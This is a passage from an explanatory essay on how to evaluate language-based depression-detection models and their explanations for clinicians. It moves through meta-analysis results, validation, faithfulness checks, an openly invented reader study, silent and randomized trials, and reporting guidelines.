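The largest pooled estimate comes from Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, in *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a preprint that excludes studies based only on social media. Across 43 studies, the models classified 80% of people correctly. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 71% in the 16 studies where it could be calculated.

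A model can have high accuracy and still miss most people with depression. One of the included studies, by de Hond and colleagues, analyzed emails from 4,070 cancer patients, 127 of whom had depression. Its model was 92.5% accurate but found only 13% of the depressed patients. Labeling every patient as not depressed would have been about 97% accurate.

Pooling also hides how much results differ between studies. Researchers measure this with $I^2$, the share of the variation that reflects real differences rather than chance. For the 80% figure, $I^2$ was 98%. Trelles and colleagues found a pooled F1 score of 82%, with an $I^2$ of 74%. Their pooled AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random depressed person above a random healthy one, was 0.84, with an $I^2$ of 71%. The AUC analysis also showed signs that small studies with poor results had gone unpublished.

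Zhang and colleagues expressed performance as the correlation between a model's output and the label, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The pooled correlation was 0.61, but the correlation in a new study could fall anywhere from 0.14 to 0.85. They rated the risk of bias as low for seven of the 15 models, unclear for six and high for two.

Two of their models illustrate that range for the 1,000 primary-care patients in the earlier example. One, with 95.5% sensitivity and 93.3% specificity, would flag 138 people, 55% of them correctly. The other had 96% sensitivity but only 25% specificity, in a sample where 78% of people were depressed. It would flag 767 people, 10% of them correctly.

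Some published figures are also wrong. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, examined 66 papers that estimated depression severity from the DAIC-WOZ interviews. Only 20 reported results on a test set not used to develop the model, and 54 relied on a single training run. At least six put pieces of the same person's interview in both the training and the test data, and another 16 described their methods too vaguely to tell. When Danylenko and Unold trained their own model without this overlap, it did worse than predicting the average score for everyone.

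### Testing the model on new patients

External validation has to come first, because an explanation can't correct a model that fails in a new clinic. The developer fixes the model and its cut-off before testing, and an independent team runs it on consecutive patients at practices that supplied no training data. Interviewers who can't see the model's output then diagnose each patient with a semistructured interview.

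Enrolling consecutive patients matters because it preserves the real proportion of people with depression. Zhou and colleagues recommend test sets in which 5% to 20% of people are depressed, instead of the half-and-half samples common in this research. If 8% of patients have major depression, a study needs 1,250 patients to include 100 who have it. If the model finds 85 of them, its true sensitivity is probably between 78% and 92%.

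By contrast, the median sample in the review by Zhang and colleagues was 110 people. In one of the few genuine outside tests in the review by Fisher and colleagues, researchers trained a model on E-DAIC and tried it on 20 university students. The model put 65% of them in the right severity group, but a sample this small is weak evidence of how well it works.

The same study should check whether the explanations change at the new site. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* points out that a model could stay accurate in a new setting while relying on different features. A depression model might be equally accurate at two practices but rely on sleep at the first and on the length of answers at the second. Doctors at the second practice would then need a different warning about its errors.

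### Checking the explanation

*Evaluating Explainability*, by FDA scientists writing in a personal capacity, proposes testing explanations in medical imaging for consistency, plausibility, fidelity (or faithfulness) and usefulness, in that order.

For depression, it would be safer to test faithfulness before plausibility. Some models trained on DAIC-WOZ relied on the interviewer's questions. Psychiatrists would reject a faithful explanation of such a model as implausible, and the developer might replace it with one that highlights the patient's remarks. If developers test plausibility first, they may discard the explanations that reveal this kind of flaw.

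A clinic could require some simple checks of any tool. Reviewers can take 200 explanations and confirm that each quotation appears in the transcript, is about the patient and has the right date. If they find no errors in 200, the true error rate could still be about 1.5%. Removing the cited phrases, and comparing the effect with that of removing random phrases, would then show whether the cited evidence affected the output.

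### A reader study for an invented tool

A reader study measures what clinicians do with an explanation, using cases whose answers the researchers already know. For example, a tool for family doctors might read an appointment transcript and the patient's PHQ-9 answers, then report either "probable major depression" or "major depression unlikely". Its explanation would quote up to three dated remarks and list what the doctor hasn't yet checked.

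The researchers collect 60 recorded appointments, each followed by a diagnostic interview. They choose 42 that the tool classified correctly and 18 that it got wrong, including nine false flags and nine missed cases. They use mistakes the tool actually made because doctors might see through the explanations for made-up mistakes more easily. One of the false flags could be Maria, whose thyroid turned out to be underactive.

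The study recruits 240 family doctors, and each judges all 60 cases:

- 20 with no AI
- 20 with the tool's output alone
- 20 with the output and the explanation

Each batch of 20 cases includes six that the tool got wrong. The researchers rotate the batches among three groups of doctors, so every case appears equally often in every condition. The doctors know that the tool makes mistakes but not how often.

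*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* compared the same three conditions, but its 35 neurosurgeons went through them one after another. Rotating the conditions is better, because otherwise doctors might improve in the last one only through practice or a second look at the case.

The researchers record four things:

- **Accuracy when the tool is right:** the share of these cases in which the doctor's final judgment matches the diagnostic interview.
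- **Accuracy when the tool is wrong:** the same share for the tool's errors. To score well here, doctors have to reject the output.
- **Time per case:** the seconds from opening the case to the final judgment.
- **Confidence:** the doctor's rating from 1 to 5, analyzed separately for cases in which the tool is wrong.

These are invented results:

| | No AI | AI alone | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
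| Accuracy when the tool is right | 74% | 84% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the tool is wrong | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Accuracy over all cases | 70% | 74% | 75% |
| Time per case | 150 seconds | 140 seconds | 165 seconds |
| Confidence when the tool is wrong | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

Doctors were most accurate overall when they saw the explanation, and a developer could truthfully advertise that. But when the tool was wrong, doctors who saw the explanation were right only 40% of the time, compared with 60% when they worked alone, and they were more confident.

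### What counts as failure

The researchers should define failure before they see any results. A reasonable rule is that the explanation fails unless the study can rule out that it lowers diagnostic accuracy by more than five percentage points, compared with AI alone, in cases where the tool is wrong. In the example clinic, a five-point drop would mean about seven more wrong diagnoses among the 138 false flags.

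In the invented study, accuracy drops by ten points on the cases the tool gets wrong. Each condition includes 1,440 decisions on these cases, which gives a margin of error of roughly four points, so the true drop is probably between 6 and 14 points. The explanation therefore fails, but removing it wouldn't make the tool safe, because the output alone also lowers accuracy on these cases, from 60% to 50%.

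Averaging over all cases hides the problem because the tool is right more often than it is wrong, and the problem is even harder to see with a more accurate tool. If the cases had matched the example clinic, where the PHQ-9 classifies 85% of patients correctly, the same doctors would have averaged 72% without AI and more than 82% with the explanation.

The patients who get flagged would still be worse off. Suppose the tool flags the same 206 patients as the PHQ-9 and doctors treat them as they did the study cases:

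| Among 206 flagged patients | No AI | AI alone | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses of depression | 50 | 57 | 61 |
| Wrong diagnoses of depression | 55 | 69 | 83 |
| Correct decisions overall | 65% | 61% | 57% |

Compared with AI alone, the explanation adds four correct diagnoses and 14 wrong ones. Researchers should therefore report results separately for correct flags, false flags, correct negatives and missed cases.

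A study this large is expensive because each doctor needs about two and a half hours. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers 31 studies of clinical decision support, which typically involved fewer than 25 clinicians. With 24 doctors, the margin of error for cases the tool gets wrong would be about 12 points, so a study could easily miss a ten-point drop.

Asking doctors for their opinion is easier, but it doesn't show whether explanations make their diagnoses more accurate. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questionnaire items such as whether a system with explanations would help the clinician make a more accurate diagnosis. Many doctors in the invented study would probably say yes. A more useful question from the same review is what was missing from the explanation.

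In a written case, the doctor can't question the patient or order a test, so researchers should also ask what the doctor would do next. In Maria's case, "check her thyroid" is a better answer than either diagnosis.

### Running the tool silently

In a silent trial, the tool analyzes real appointments as they happen, but the doctors don't see the results. The trial shows how well the tool works with poor recordings, half-finished questionnaires and patients who bring a relative. It also shows how many flags a doctor would get each day and how often the explanation would arrive after the patient had left.

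The researchers would have to offer diagnostic interviews to everyone the tool flags and to a random sample of the others. Comparing the output with the doctors' own diagnoses wouldn't be enough, because doctors miss about half of all cases of major depression.

Silence also needs an exception for suicide risk. If a patient tells the doctor about a plan to end her life and the tool records it, someone with clinical training has to review the remark the same day, not six months later, and contact the practice if necessary.

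### A trial with patients

The last step is a randomized trial that measures what happens to patients. It should assign whole practices, rather than individual patients, to use the tool or not, because a doctor who has learned from its explanations can't forget them when seeing the next patient. The main outcome could be depressive symptoms after six months. The trial should also count wrong diagnoses, unnecessary prescriptions, missed suicide risk and the time doctors spend.

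Finding more depression isn't enough, because patients benefit only if effective treatment follows.

Prospective trials are rare. In the review by Zhou and colleagues, a table lists none among the 11 studies that combined several kinds of data, but the text says that 82% lacked one, which would mean that two studies had one.

This kind of trial can test the whole tool but is a poor way to test the explanation separately. Suppose 30% of depressed patients recover with AI alone and the explanation raises this to 33%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 3,800 depressed patients in each group. At 8% prevalence, the practices would have to screen roughly 47,000 people per group, and more because patients at the same practice tend to have similar results. It makes more sense to test the explanation in the reader study and then run the trial on the version that passes.

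### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Three checklists tell researchers what to report at different stages. They don't say how good the results have to be.

| Guideline | Type of study | What it asks about human use |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI, 2024 | Developing or validating a prediction model | Whether users have to handle the input data or interact with the model, and what expertise they need |
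| DECIDE-AI, 2022 | Early, small-scale use with real patients | What users saw, how they were trained, how often they agreed with the system, why they departed from its advice and whether they changed their minds |
| CONSORT-AI, 2020 | Randomized trials | Which version the trial used, what it produced, how the output contributed to decisions and what errors it made |

DECIDE-AI is the most useful reporting guideline for evaluating explanations. It covers the stage between silent testing, when the tool runs without doctors seeing its output, and a full trial. At this stage, a few doctors use the tool under close supervision. The guideline calls for researchers to report whether doctors agreed with the tool and whether they changed their minds because of it. These results can show whether doctors followed bad advice, provided the researchers also report when the advice was wrong.

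None of the three has an item on whether an explanation is faithful. A developer could follow all of them by publishing a screenshot of the explanation and describing how doctors used it. A study of a depression detector should also report the method that produced the explanation, the results of the faithfulness tests, and doctors' accuracy when the model was right and when it was wrong.

### Models that change every few months

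Developers can reasonably object that all this takes too long. The five steps could take four or five years, while companies release new versions of their language models every few months. By the time a trial's results came out, the tested model might be several generations old and much less accurate than its successors. Meanwhile, patients would go without a better tool.

One reply is that a clinic can keep using the version of the model that passed, just as it keeps using a questionnaire from 1999. Depression doesn't change every few months, so an older model that doctors use safely may be more useful than a newer one that nobody has tested with them. The developer has to be able to keep the old version running, which is difficult if it rents the model from a company that can withdraw it. Models that the developer can download and store avoid this problem.

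Even a locked model can become less accurate if the clinic installs new recording software, its mix of patients changes, or doctors change how they ask about mood. The clinic would therefore need to repeat the diagnostic interviews with a small sample of patients, perhaps every year.

The other reply is to re-test each new version without repeating every step. Much of what a trial measures, such as whether flagged patients get a full assessment and whether treatment follows, depends more on the clinic than on the model. The developer can run the new version on a stored set of cases and see which outputs and explanations change. Overall accuracy won't show these changes, because two versions that each classify 850 of 1,000 patients correctly could disagree on as many as 300 of them. Two models with similar accuracy can also produce quite different explanations, as Ahmed and colleagues found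 with activity data.

How much to repeat should depend on what changed:

| Change | Test to repeat |
|---|---|
| Faster software, identical outputs and explanations | Stored cases only |
| Some outputs change | External validation on recent patients, then silent running beside the old version |
| Explanations change in content or layout | Faithfulness tests and a new reader study |
| New purpose or new group of patients, such as teenagers | All five steps |

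The developer and the clinic should agree on these rules before the first update. The FDA already lets device makers get approval for some future changes in advance, along with the tests for them. An independent group should hold the stored cases and replace some of them regularly, because a developer who sees the same 60 cases after every update will eventually tune the model to them.
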